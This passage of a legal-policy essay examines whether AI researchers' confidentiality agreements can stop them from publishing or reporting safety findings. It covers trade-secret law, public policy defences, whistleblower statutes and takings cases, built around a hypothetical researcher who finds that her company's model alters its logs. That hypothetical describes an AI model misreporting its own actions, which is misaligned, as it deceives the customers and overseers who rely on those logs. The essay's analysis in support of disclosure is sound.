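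### Whether the argument proves too much

Every trade secret affects outsiders. If a soft-drink company published its recipe, rivals could copy it and people would pay less for the drink. Once an invention exists, sharing it often helps others more than it hurts the inventor, so *v* + *e* might exceed *c* for much of what any company knows. If the argument from externalities implies that trade secrets should be abolished, it contains a mistake.

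One mistake would be to leave out the inventions that companies would develop only if they could keep them secret. For a training method, that loss to outsiders could be large enough to make *e* negative. The loss should be smaller for news of a defect, because companies don't do research to find defects they can conceal.

Concealing a harm is also morally different from withholding a benefit. People who don't know the recipe are no worse off than if the soft-drink company had never existed. Ruth's customers may be worse off, because they rely on a model that the company sold them and described as safe. They therefore have a better claim to know about the altered logs than rivals have to know about the training method, even if each disclosure would be worth $1 million to outsiders.

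This distinction leaves out some valuable research. If Ruth invented a better way to test any model for dishonesty, her company would harm nobody by keeping the method secret, even if other companies' customers might gain a lot from it. A publication right based on harm to outsiders wouldn't cover her method.

DeNoble made a similar distinction. He accepted that companies hold back work on a product or wait for a patent, but he thought Philip Morris was blocking his paper "simply because the company didn't like what it said". The distinction can also apply within a single project, as his other research shows. He found that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another chemical in cigarette smoke, were together more rewarding to rats than their separate effects would predict. Equal amounts seemed to have the strongest effect. Philip Morris considered this so confidential that it gave acetaldehyde a code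 name, E-44. The best ratio looks like a trade secret, and publishing it could have helped rivals make cigarettes more addictive. A review could have removed the ratio but let DeNoble report that the two chemicals strengthened each other, which smokers had good reason to want to know.

Lawmakers have drawn lines like this in the state laws on NDAs, which protect people who report misconduct while leaving trade secrets confidential. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law-review note, argues more generally that courts could enforce confidentiality agreements less broadly without threatening the most valuable business information, because other areas of law already largely protect it.

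A milder approach would leave the contract in force but change how courts read it. *Other People's Contracts*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that courts interpret ambiguous terms so that they don't harm third parties. If Ruth had promised to protect "proprietary information", a court could decide that the phrase doesn't cover a danger to customers. The company's lawyers could defeat this rule by listing safety findings in the next version of the clause, but that would at least make recruits notice what they were promising to hide.

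### Who should decide for the public

Even if outsiders have a strong claim to Ruth's findings, she may be the wrong person to act on it. Voters elect legislators to balance the interests of customers, companies and researchers, and can remove them if they do it badly, but they have no such control over Ruth. She knows her experiment well, but she may have little idea how many people rely on the affected feature or whether a criminal could use her paper, and she might enjoy the attention publication would bring. Outsiders can't always check such a judgment even afterwards, as the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals shows.

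The danger grows with the number of people who have the right, a problem the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 researchers know how to carry out the cyberattack, and publishing the method would be harmful. The most optimistic researcher effectively decides whether it is published, so if each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 64 percent.

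That is a good reason not to let every researcher estimate *e* and act on the answer. It is a much weaker reason to reject a statute that lists the kinds of findings researchers may publish, because legislators would then do most of the weighing and Ruth would only decide whether to use the right. Legislators could leave instructions for attacks and weapons off the list, or have researchers report them confidentially to a regulator.

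Leaving the matter entirely to legislators works only if they know about the problem. Waxman's staff met DeNoble in March 1994, more than ten years after Philip Morris made him withdraw the paper. Until someone inside a company speaks or its documents leak, legislators can be as ignorant as the customers in Coase's bargain. Until then, the company's executives, who are also unelected, decide what the public learns, and they have a financial interest in that decision.

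The objection does support going to a regulator first when a finding might be dangerous, because a confidential report would let officials consider the risks before anyone published. But such a report wouldn't always replace publication, since other scientists need to see a result to test it and build on it. Henningfield complained of six lost years of research, and a confidential report to the FDA in 1983 would not have prevented that loss.

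### Whether liability and regulation already do the work

A company that has to pay for the harm its products cause already has a reason to disclose their flaws, even if Ruth's contract stays the same. Suppose the altered logs will do $1 million of damage to customers unless the company discloses them at a cost of $200,000. If it were certain to pay for the damage, it would disclose. But it will pay only if customers discover the flaw, connect it to their losses and win in court. If the chance of all three is 10 percent, the company expects to pay $100,000, so it saves money by staying silent. Disclosure becomes cheaper only if the company thinks the chance is above 20 percent, and Ruth's silence helps keep the chance low.

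Liability can also give a company a reason to suppress research, since a paper that warns customers may become evidence for people suing it. Philip Morris closed DeNoble's laboratory for roughly this reason, if the explanation he got was accurate. In 2006 the judge in the government's case found that over about fifty years various tobacco companies had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" to protect themselves from smokers' lawsuits and avoid regulation (reproduced in *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco*, 2009). She also criticized the industry's lawyers, who "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake" (quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*).

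The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* found the companies liable under a law against organised racketeering, 23 years after DeNoble first withdrew his paper. The judge did not accept everything the government alleged. Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that she found no proof that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, a finding that bears on DeNoble's belief that Philip Morris had abandoned promising work on a safer product. Courts have an advantage over publication by one researcher because they hear both sides before reaching a conclusion.

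Regulators can act sooner than courts, but they often depend on information from inside companies. In *Written Direct Testimony David Kessler* (2004), Kessler explained that when he led the FDA in the 1990s, the agency needed evidence that manufacturers intended the nicotine in cigarettes to affect the body before it could treat nicotine as a drug. More recently, Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that whistleblowers prompted significantly more government safety inspections after states limited NDAs. Regulators had apparently been missing problems that employees knew about.

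A regulator that tested AI models itself would depend less on the companies' researchers. If it was likely to find the altered logs within a month, Ruth's paper would give customers only a month's warning, and *e* would be much smaller. Good outside testing would therefore weaken the case for a publication right. But the regulator would have to think of comparing the model's logs with what the model had done, which Ruth already knows to do.

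## When the law refuses to enforce agreements to stay silent

Ruth's contract doesn't settle whether she is free to tell a regulator what she knows, although the main objection to a publication right assumes that courts would enforce her promise of silence as written. Judges have long refused to enforce some such promises, and legislators have overridden others, so no employer gets complete control over what its researchers say. How much these exceptions help Ruth depends mostly on whether she wants to report her finding to an official or publish it.

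### The public policy defence

Under the public policy defence, a court may refuse to enforce a contract term when enforcement would harm the public more than it serves the parties. American courts often start from section 178 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a 1981 summary of contract law. Under that section, a term is unenforceable if a statute makes it so, or if a public policy against such terms clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

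A judge considers, in the company's favour, what the parties were entitled to expect, what either would forfeit without enforcement, and any special public interest in enforcing the term. The judge weighs these against the factors in Ruth's favour, which are how firmly statutes and earlier decisions support the opposing policy, whether refusing enforcement would advance it, and how serious any misconduct was. The word "clearly" helps the company, because Ruth loses if the two sides are about equal. But she doesn't have to show that anyone misled or pressured her when she signed, so the defence is available even to a well-paid expert who knew what she was agreeing to.

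Garfield (1998), in *Promises of Silence*, applied this test to agreements not to speak and argued that judges should enforce them unless the public's interest in the information clearly outweighs the interest in keeping it confidential. Two kinds of promise are easy to judge. Courts enforce a promise to protect a trade secret, since the law protects trade secrets even without a contract. They don't enforce a promise to conceal a crime, and in most US states taking money for such a promise is itself a crime.

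For everything in between, Garfield wanted judges to look at how lawmakers had balanced secrecy against openness in other law. Defamation law, for example, penalises only false statements, so a court might hesitate to enforce a contract that forbids true ones. That would make the non-disparagement clause one of the weakest parts of Ruth's contract. An employer could reply that people often promise more than the law otherwise requires. Garfield himself mentions that someone who looks after a horse owes it only reasonable care but can promise it the best stable.

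The most useful precedent he discusses is *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Co.* (1972). An oil company hired a firm to survey its well and had it promise not to share the results with anyone else. The survey showed that the company was taking oil from under neighbouring land, and the surveyors told the neighbours. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise, even though the company might not have committed a crime. The neighbours had a claim to the information because it concerned an injury to them, and Ruth's customers are in a similar position. But the surveyors could warn only the people affected, whereas Ruth would also be informing her company's competitors if she published.

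Garfield was more cautious about research. He thought an employer had a stronger argument for suppressing research results, even ones suggesting its products were dangerous, than for stopping an employee from telling a victim about a theft. Courts sometimes treat health and safety studies as trade secrets, and he left the outcome to the facts of each case. He also distinguished suing employees from firing them, so a company might be unable to collect damages from Ruth for publishing but still be free to fire her.

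### A teacher, a nurse and the limits of the defence

Hoffman and Lampmann (2019), in *Hushing Contracts*, argue that the public policy defence exists mainly to limit harm to people outside the contract. They wrote about agreements that hide sexual misconduct, which they thought courts should generally refuse to enforce even when both sides had freely consented. A judge who accepted this view would spend less time on whether Ruth made a fair bargain and more on how her silence harms the company's customers.

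The cases they collected show that judges' decisions are hard to predict. In *Bowman v. Parma Board of Education* (1988), an Ohio school district had promised not to reveal that a teacher had molested pupils. A board member warned the teacher's new district. The court held the promise void because enforcing it would have exposed children to an unacceptable risk.

In *Giannecchini v. Hospital of St. Raphael* (2000), a Connecticut hospital had dismissed a nurse for serious medication errors and promised not to tell future employers about the dismissal, but then told one. The judge recognised that such promises put patients at risk but "unhappily" enforced this one, deferring to the state legislature, which had already made rules on the privacy of employment records.

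Both disclosures went to an employer that had an obvious need for the information. Hoffman and Lampmann found that people who leak to the media and then rely on public policy rarely, if ever, succeed. So Ruth would probably have a better chance warning a hospital that was relying on the altered logs than posting her paper online.

Hoffman and Lampmann admit that their theory also has a problem with scope. Nearly every contract leaves some outsider worse off, and judges aren't well placed to measure by how much. They think courts manage in practice by voiding agreements that hide physical or severe emotional risks from victims whom the parties could easily have identified. By that standard, Ruth's case depends heavily on how customers use the model. Her argument is strong if nurses rely on its logs to know which patients have had their medicine, but a court would probably enforce her promise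 if the model helps shops write advertisements.

The defence also works only in court, so it can stop a company from suing over a broken promise but not from paying someone for each month of silence. Hoffman and Lampmann point out that such payments would let a company buy much the same result without going to a judge. Unvested equity already works a little like this, since a researcher who stays quiet keeps her job and more of her equity vests every month.

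### Trade secrets that bear on public safety

Even without a contract, the company could sue Ruth for disclosing a trade secret. But in comment c to section 40 of its summary of trade-secret law, the American Law Institute states that a privilege to disclose "is likely to be recognized" for information relevant to public health or safety, a crime, a tort (a wrong that people can sue over), or "other matters of substantial public concern".

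This wording helps Ruth because it covers more than reports to officials. But it is a prediction of what courts will do and doesn't bind them, and it makes the privilege depend on the kind of information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person got the information. Under the same comment, a former employee who publishes trade secrets in retaliation for a dismissal is liable. If Ruth published her paper a week after the company fired her, its lawyers would surely cite that rule against her.

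Even if the privilege defeats a trade-secret claim, the company could still sue Ruth for breach of contract. The American Law Institute says agreements to protect trade secrets are generally enforceable as written, which favours the company if the information is a trade secret. If it isn't, the clause may be an unreasonable restraint of trade, though the Institute accepts that protecting a company's reputation can sometimes justify stopping people from using even public information. Ruth therefore has the most protection for disclosing the bare fact that the model alters its logs, the part of the paper the company has the least claim to own.

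### A breath-testing machine and a spy's memoir

Courts have disagreed over employees who took their information directly to the public. *Lion Laboratories v. Evans*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1984, is one of the best precedents for Ruth. Lion made a machine that police used to measure the alcohol in drivers' breath. Two former Lion technicians gave the press internal papers that cast doubt on the machine's accuracy. Lion got an injunction to stop publication, arguing that the papers were confidential and that it owned the copyright in them.

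The Court of Appeal agreed that the papers were confidential but lifted the ban. Innocent drivers could lose their licences or even go to prison because of an inaccurate machine, and the judges thought the public interest in knowing about the doubts outweighed Lion's rights. They didn't require proof that anyone had been wrongly convicted or that Lion had done anything wrong. This matters to Ruth because her company may have broken no law by selling a flawed model.

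The decision has limits, though. It concerned a temporary injunction, so the court didn't finally decide whether the technicians owed Lion damages. The judges also accepted that some confidential information should go to the police or another official body instead of the press. And errors in few products are as dangerous as errors in a device whose readings can be used to convict people.

The U.S. Supreme Court did enforce such an agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, had promised when he joined not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about the American withdrawal from South Vietnam without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. The Court still ruled against him, six to three and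 without hearing oral argument, and made him hand over all his profits from the book and submit future writing for approval.

An AI company could use this reasoning to defend publication review. The CIA complained that Snepp had skipped the review, which mattered because an officer can't always tell which harmless-looking details will help an enemy. A researcher may likewise not realise which details of an experiment would help a competitor or a criminal. But the argument is weaker against Ruth, who submitted her paper and had it refused. The Supreme Court also treated the CIA as a special kind of employer, with a legal duty to protect intelligence sources. The dissenting judges relied on cases about ordinary employment contracts, but the majority held that law made to protect business competition had no bearing on a CIA contract. A private company can't easily rely on that distinction unless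 its researchers are handling government secrets.

### Statutes that override a promise

Congress made some of these outcomes more predictable in 2016 by passing the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The Act gives people immunity from federal and state trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court papers filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that deal with confidential information, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if they sue an employee under the Act.

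The immunity could cover Ruth's whole paper, including the training method. If she suspected that the company's safety statement was deceptive enough to break consumer-protection law, she could send everything to the Federal Trade Commission in confidence. The statute protects her from trade-secret claims, but it doesn't expressly void her confidentiality clause, so the company might still sue her for breach of contract. A court would probably be reluctant to let it get around the immunity that way.

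Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid a $130,000 penalty for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the investigations without permission. The SEC knew of nobody whom the warning had stopped from contacting its staff. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under the same rule.

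California went further for AI companies in SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models that took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from adopting or enforcing contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting dangers, and from retaliating against those who report them. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer who trains models, or an economist who studies their effect on jobs, could easily fall outside the law's coverage.

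Qualifying employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

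Ruth's job probably qualifies her, but her finding may not. In most offices, altered logs are unlikely to lead to 50 deaths. Deception by a model can count as a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the state, but only if it happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Ruth found the deception in internal tests. She might do better to report that the company had made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, if its safety statement covered that subject.

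The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 also protects some public disclosures. It covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety and consumer protection, and the EU's AI Act extends that coverage to breaches of the act itself. Someone who wants to go public normally has to report to an authority first and wait, usually three months, for appropriate action. They can go public without doing this if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. Article 24 forbids employers to remove these rights by contract. People who meet the conditions also aren't liable for breaking a promise of secrecy if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

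Britain has had a similar rule since the late 1990s. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent a "protected disclosure". For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several problems, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. A danger can qualify even if nobody has broken the law.

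Disclosures to the public must meet stricter conditions than disclosures to the employer or a regulator. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, act reasonably and not act for personal gain. Unless the matter is exceptionally serious, the worker must also have a good reason for going outside official channels. Having already told the employer substantially the same thing can be a good reason. If Ruth worked in London, she might meet that condition just by sending her paper to publication review.

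### Telling an official and telling the public

The main difference among these laws is whom they let an employee tell.

| Rule | Report to an authority | Publication | What the information has to concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy defence (US) | Often protected | Possible, but hard to predict | Harm that clearly outweighs the interest in enforcement |
| Trade-secret privilege (US) | Likely to be protected | Possible | Health, safety, crime, tort or another substantial public concern |
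| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US) | Protected if confidential | Not protected | A suspected violation of law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US) | Protected if made to the SEC | Not protected | A possible securities violation |
| SB 53 (California) | Protected for certain safety staff | Not protected | A catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Protected | Protected in limited cases | A breach of EU law in a listed field |
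| Employment Rights Act (Britain) | Protected if made to the right body | Protected under extra conditions | Lawbreaking, danger to health or safety, and certain other problems |

A company can satisfy most of the US statutes with one sentence in its contract permitting reports to government agencies. OpenAI's exit papers contained such a sentence and still forbade criticism for life. So the statutes limit what silence an employer can buy, but they barely reduce its control over publication.

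Legislators in all these places have decided that some promises of silence shouldn't bind, however well the employer paid for them. This is awkward for anyone who objects to a publication right on the ground that contracts should always bind. A defender of contract can take the more reasonable position that the law should override a promise only as far as necessary. A confidential report informs an official of the danger without revealing the training method to competitors, so it harms the company less than publication would. On that view, the usual American rule is a sensible compromise rather than an inconsistency.

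The compromise works best when the official can understand the report and has the power to act on it. Suppose Ruth sends her measured rates to the attorney general's office. If nobody there can interpret them, or no law forbids the flaw, her customers will know as little as before. The British and EU rules deal with this better because they let some people go public after an official channel fails. But they are harder to use, since Ruth would have to judge whether she met several conditions and could lose her protection if she was wrong.

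Even in Britain, she probably couldn't safely publish her paper as she wrote it. She could argue that customers needed to know about the altered logs, and that the measured rates showed how serious the problem was. She would find it hard to argue that customers needed the training method, so a tribunal might well find including it unreasonable. In the US, she could perhaps defend a short public warning under the trade-secret privilege and the public policy defence, but she wouldn't know whether either defence worked until a judge ruled.

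None of these laws treats publishing research as valuable in itself, so a publication right that covered findings unrelated to danger or wrongdoing would depart significantly from existing law. A right limited to serious dangers in products already on sale would depart from it much less, especially in Britain.

### Bills in Congress

Ordinary whistleblower laws in the US mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws did little for the staff who signed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would partly fill that gap by covering dangers as well as violations.

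Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Twenty-two organisations wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Sayidali and colleagues were still proposing improvements to the bill in August. It doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026, and if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

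The bill would let employees take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. If the company fired them for it, they could get their jobs back and double their lost pay. That would protect Ruth's job, which SEC Rule 21F-17 and the public policy defence mostly don't do. But the bill doesn't cover telling the public, so she still couldn't publish her paper under it.

Protection from dismissal also depends on proving why someone was fired. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show that retaliation is hard to prove. The public facts don't settle who is right. An employer with a genuine reason to dismiss a critic also needs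 to be able to do so.

### Why void clauses still deter

A right to ignore part of a contract helps only people who know they have it and dare to rely on it. A colleague of Ruth's may read a clause that forbids all disclosure and obey it. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, argues that this gives companies a reason to include terms they know to be void. Most contracts never reach a court, so these terms still influence people. If a contract does reach a court, the judge normally just strikes out the term, and the company is no worse off than if it had never included it.

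Noncompete agreements provide the best evidence that void terms affect behaviour. In the 2014 survey by Starr, Prescott and Bishara, employees in California were as likely to have a noncompete as employees in Florida, although California courts won't enforce one and Florida courts often will. About 40 percent of people with noncompetes said the agreement had been a factor in turning down a job with a competitor, and the figure was roughly the same whether or not their state enforced noncompetes. People's beliefs about the law and reminders from their employers predicted their decisions much better than the law itself.

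These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of the agreement from differences between people who sign one and people who don't. An experiment on leases, which Wilf-Townsend also describes, avoids that problem. Meirav Furth-Matzkin showed each participant one of three versions of a lease and asked whether the landlord would have to pay for damage caused by the landlord's own negligence. The correct answer was yes. Participants could search the internet, and she paid them for answering correctly.

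| What the lease stated | Participants who thought the landlord was liable |
|---|---|
| The landlord is liable | 89% |
| Nothing about liability | 72% |
| The landlord is not liable (an unenforceable term) | 32% |

The void term more than halved the share of people who understood their rights, compared with a lease that didn't mention the subject. A company that adds an invalid ban on reporting to officials can therefore leave its staff knowing less about their rights than if the contract didn't mention reporting.

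Well-paid researchers can ask a lawyer, but the answer may be uncertain. A lawyer can be fairly definite about a report to the SEC, but can give Ruth only a probability that the public policy defence would succeed. Suppose the lawyer tells her that a court has a 70 percent chance of refusing to enforce the clause, and that she would owe $2 million if it did enforce it. Suppose also that defending the case would cost her $300,000 either way, since American courts usually leave each side to pay its own lawyers. Publishing would then cost her $900,000 on average, even though she would probably win.

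Confidentiality clauses can also silence people who never signed them. In 1995 the broadcaster CBS cancelled an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, because it feared that his old employer would sue it for interfering with his confidentiality agreement. Wigand had promised not to disparage the company or disclose anything he had learned there. As Garfield recounts, no court had decided whether that agreement was enforceable. CBS broadcast the interview only after other news organisations had published his accusations. A scientific journal might hesitate to publish Ruth's paper for fear of a similar lawsuit.

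Wilf-Townsend proposes penalising companies that put clearly unenforceable terms into contracts they offer to large numbers of people. Without a penalty, including such a term costs a company nothing. The company can check a term once and spread the cost over thousands of contracts, while each person who signs would otherwise have to pay for separate advice. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, he would let public authorities seek damages set by statute. If the amount were $1,000 per contract, a company that gave an unlawful clause to 5,000 employees would owe $5 million.

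The proposal only partly fits AI companies. Wilf-Townsend had in mind consumers and ordinary employees dealing with a much more sophisticated company, not the few star researchers who negotiate their own contracts.

A more serious difficulty is that the penalty would apply only to terms that were clearly unenforceable when the company used them. A clause that forbids reports to the SEC meets that test, but one that forbids Ruth to publish a safety finding usually doesn't, because its validity depends on how a judge would weigh the facts. Penalising companies for guessing wrong about such clauses would be unfair and might lead them to drop terms that protect real trade secrets. Lawmakers who wanted to deter bans on publishing safety findings would first have to state which findings no contract may suppress.

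## What employers would lose if signed terms were overridden

Once lawmakers had listed the findings that no contract may suppress, they would have to decide which contracts the list applied to. Employers' complaint that they had already paid for silence would be strongest if the list applied to existing contracts.

Suppose Ruth's employer has paid her an extra $50,000 a year to keep its secrets. If a law freed her to publish everything after four years, the company would lose the secrets and have nothing to show for the $200,000. It also showed her the training method because it trusted her promise, and it can't undo that. If it had known about the law in advance, it could have offered her less, shown her less or dropped the project. So the company would have a real grievance, even if the law did the public a lot of good.

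### Contracts already signed

A law limited to new contracts would avoid this problem but might achieve little for years. Researchers rarely sign a new contract mid-job, and their promises of confidentiality still bind them after they leave, so most people who understand the models now on sale would have to stay silent. A compromise is to cover old contracts, but only for findings made after the law takes effect. Ruth's company could then keep secret what it had already learned, and could consider the law when it next set her salary. It would still lose something if it had granted her equity expecting many more years of secrecy.

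US measures have differed in how far they override existing contracts. The Speak Out Act of 2022 stops employers from enforcing nondisclosure agreements in sexual harassment and assault cases if the employee signed before the dispute arose. It applies to every claim filed after it became law, however old the agreement. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule that would have voided existing noncompetes for most workers but left those of senior executives in force, partly because executives were more likely to have bargained over them. A Texas court set the rule aside before it took effect, and the commission stopped defending it in 2025.

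An exception like the one for executives could apply to AI researchers who negotiated their terms and were highly paid in return. But it would deny publication rights to the people most likely to know about serious flaws, and high pay is poor evidence that someone negotiated a confidentiality clause.

The US Constitution's Contract Clause forbids states, but not Congress, to impair contracts, and the Supreme Court applies it less strictly than its wording suggests. In *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Court let Minnesota postpone foreclosures on existing mortgages during the Depression. Judges now ask whether a law substantially impairs a contract and, if so, whether it is a reasonable way to serve a significant public purpose. A state law that released researchers from existing promises only to disclose serious dangers would have a fair chance of passing that test.

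### When disclosure takes property

Employers have a stronger constitutional argument under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets that state law recognizes as property.

To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to send confidential data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress changed the secrecy rules twice. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explains how the Supreme Court treated each period.

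| When Monsanto submitted the data | The pesticide statute's rule on secrecy | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | None | No |
| 1972 to 1978 | The EPA could not disclose data marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After 1978 | The EPA could disclose health, safety and environmental data, even if secret | No |

The result depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it handed over the data. After 1978 it knew the terms and chose to seek permission to sell its pesticides anyway. A company that did its research after a publication right became law would be in a similar position. One whose secrets were older could say that it had relied on the trade-secret law in force at the time.

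The 1978 rules also divide information much as the property argument suggested dividing Ruth's paper. Congress opened up pesticide safety data but exempted manufacturing and quality-control processes. In Ruth's paper, the altered logs correspond to the safety data and the training method to a manufacturing process.

Monsanto's case differs from Ruth's in one way that helps her employer. Monsanto gave its data to the government in return for a licence, but an AI company doesn't normally need a licence to sell a model or employ a researcher. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for growers' property, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. Lawyers could dispute whether a frontier model is more like raisins or dangerous pesticides.

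Employers did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), where the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. Musser (2026) writes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that this is the only time a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

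The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret formula destroys all of the owner's property in it, which automatically makes it a taking. The other thought the automatic rule applied only to land, and used the more flexible test from *Penn Central* (1978), under which judges consider the owner's economic loss, the expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and the character of what the government did. Because the two judges did not agree on the reasoning, the decision is a weak guide to later cases. It also concerned something close to a recipe, so it would help Ruth's company protect the training method more than the fact that the model alters its logs.

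In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit was much less sympathetic to companies. Oregon makes drug manufacturers report information about their prices, and lets the state publish trade secrets from those reports if the public interest requires it. The state had never used that power, but the manufacturers argued that any use of it without compensation would be a taking. The court disagreed, partly because companies in a heavily regulated industry should expect new disclosure rules. It left the manufacturers free to challenge a particular disclosure later.

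The drug manufacturers have asked the Supreme Court whether companies in highly regulated industries have no reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*. In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its opinion on the case. The justices eventually hear roughly 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which they ask for the government's opinion, according to a figure quoted by Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation. A ruling for the manufacturers would make any disclosure law riskier. Even a ruling for Oregon might do little to support disclosure laws for AI companies, which have been regulated for far less time than drug makers.

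### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI is already making much of the employer's argument in court, though against a different kind of law. AB 2013, which California's governor signed in September 2024, makes developers of generative AI post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their models. It took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models released since January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

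xAI sued three days before the law took effect. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets that would lose their value if rivals learned them. It began investing in them in early 2023, about a year before a legislator introduced the bill, and California offered no compensation. It also argued that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

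Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a general summary would give away much, since a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. Hattingh also questions whether xAI could reasonably have expected to escape regulation in such a new industry, when California already required disclosures about products from pesticides to cookware. But he thinks California has a weaker case for covering older models. The state can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business there, and a company can decide whether to release its next model on those terms, but it can't undo the release of its last one. Employers could raise the same objection to a law that released researchers from promises they had already made.

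In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too vague, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) in *Trade Secrets 2026*. It can't have helped xAI that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without going to court, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out.

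xAI appealed and put its case to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, stresses in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it doesn't require companies to publish source code or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If xAI loses because a summary reveals no secrets, the case won't settle what happens when a disclosure does reveal them, as Ruth's account of the training method would.

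One of xAI's arguments helps Ruth. xAI complains that AB 2013 gives consumers technical details they can't use, when consumers care about how well a model performs, and that the law doesn't make developers warn the public about dangers. Ruth wants to publish the kind of information that xAI thinks consumers would find useful.

### A researcher's right and a company's duty

AB 2013 requires a company to publish information, whereas a publication right would stop a company from punishing a researcher who published. The company wouldn't have to say anything itself, so it would have a harder time arguing that the law compelled its speech. The government wouldn't acquire or publish the secret either.

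An employer could answer with *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which xAI also relies on. California had let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, whether or not the farmers agreed. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the state sent none of its own staff onto the land. A company could argue that a law forbidding it to stop Ruth from publishing would likewise take its secrets, because it could no longer exclude people from them.

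The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the farmers hadn't invited the organisers in, while Ruth's company hired her and showed her the information. The Court also accepted that the government does not take property when it enforces limits that property law has long placed on owners. The trade-secret privilege for matters of public health and safety may be one of those limits. A right to disclose a danger would therefore be easier to defend than a right to disclose the training method.

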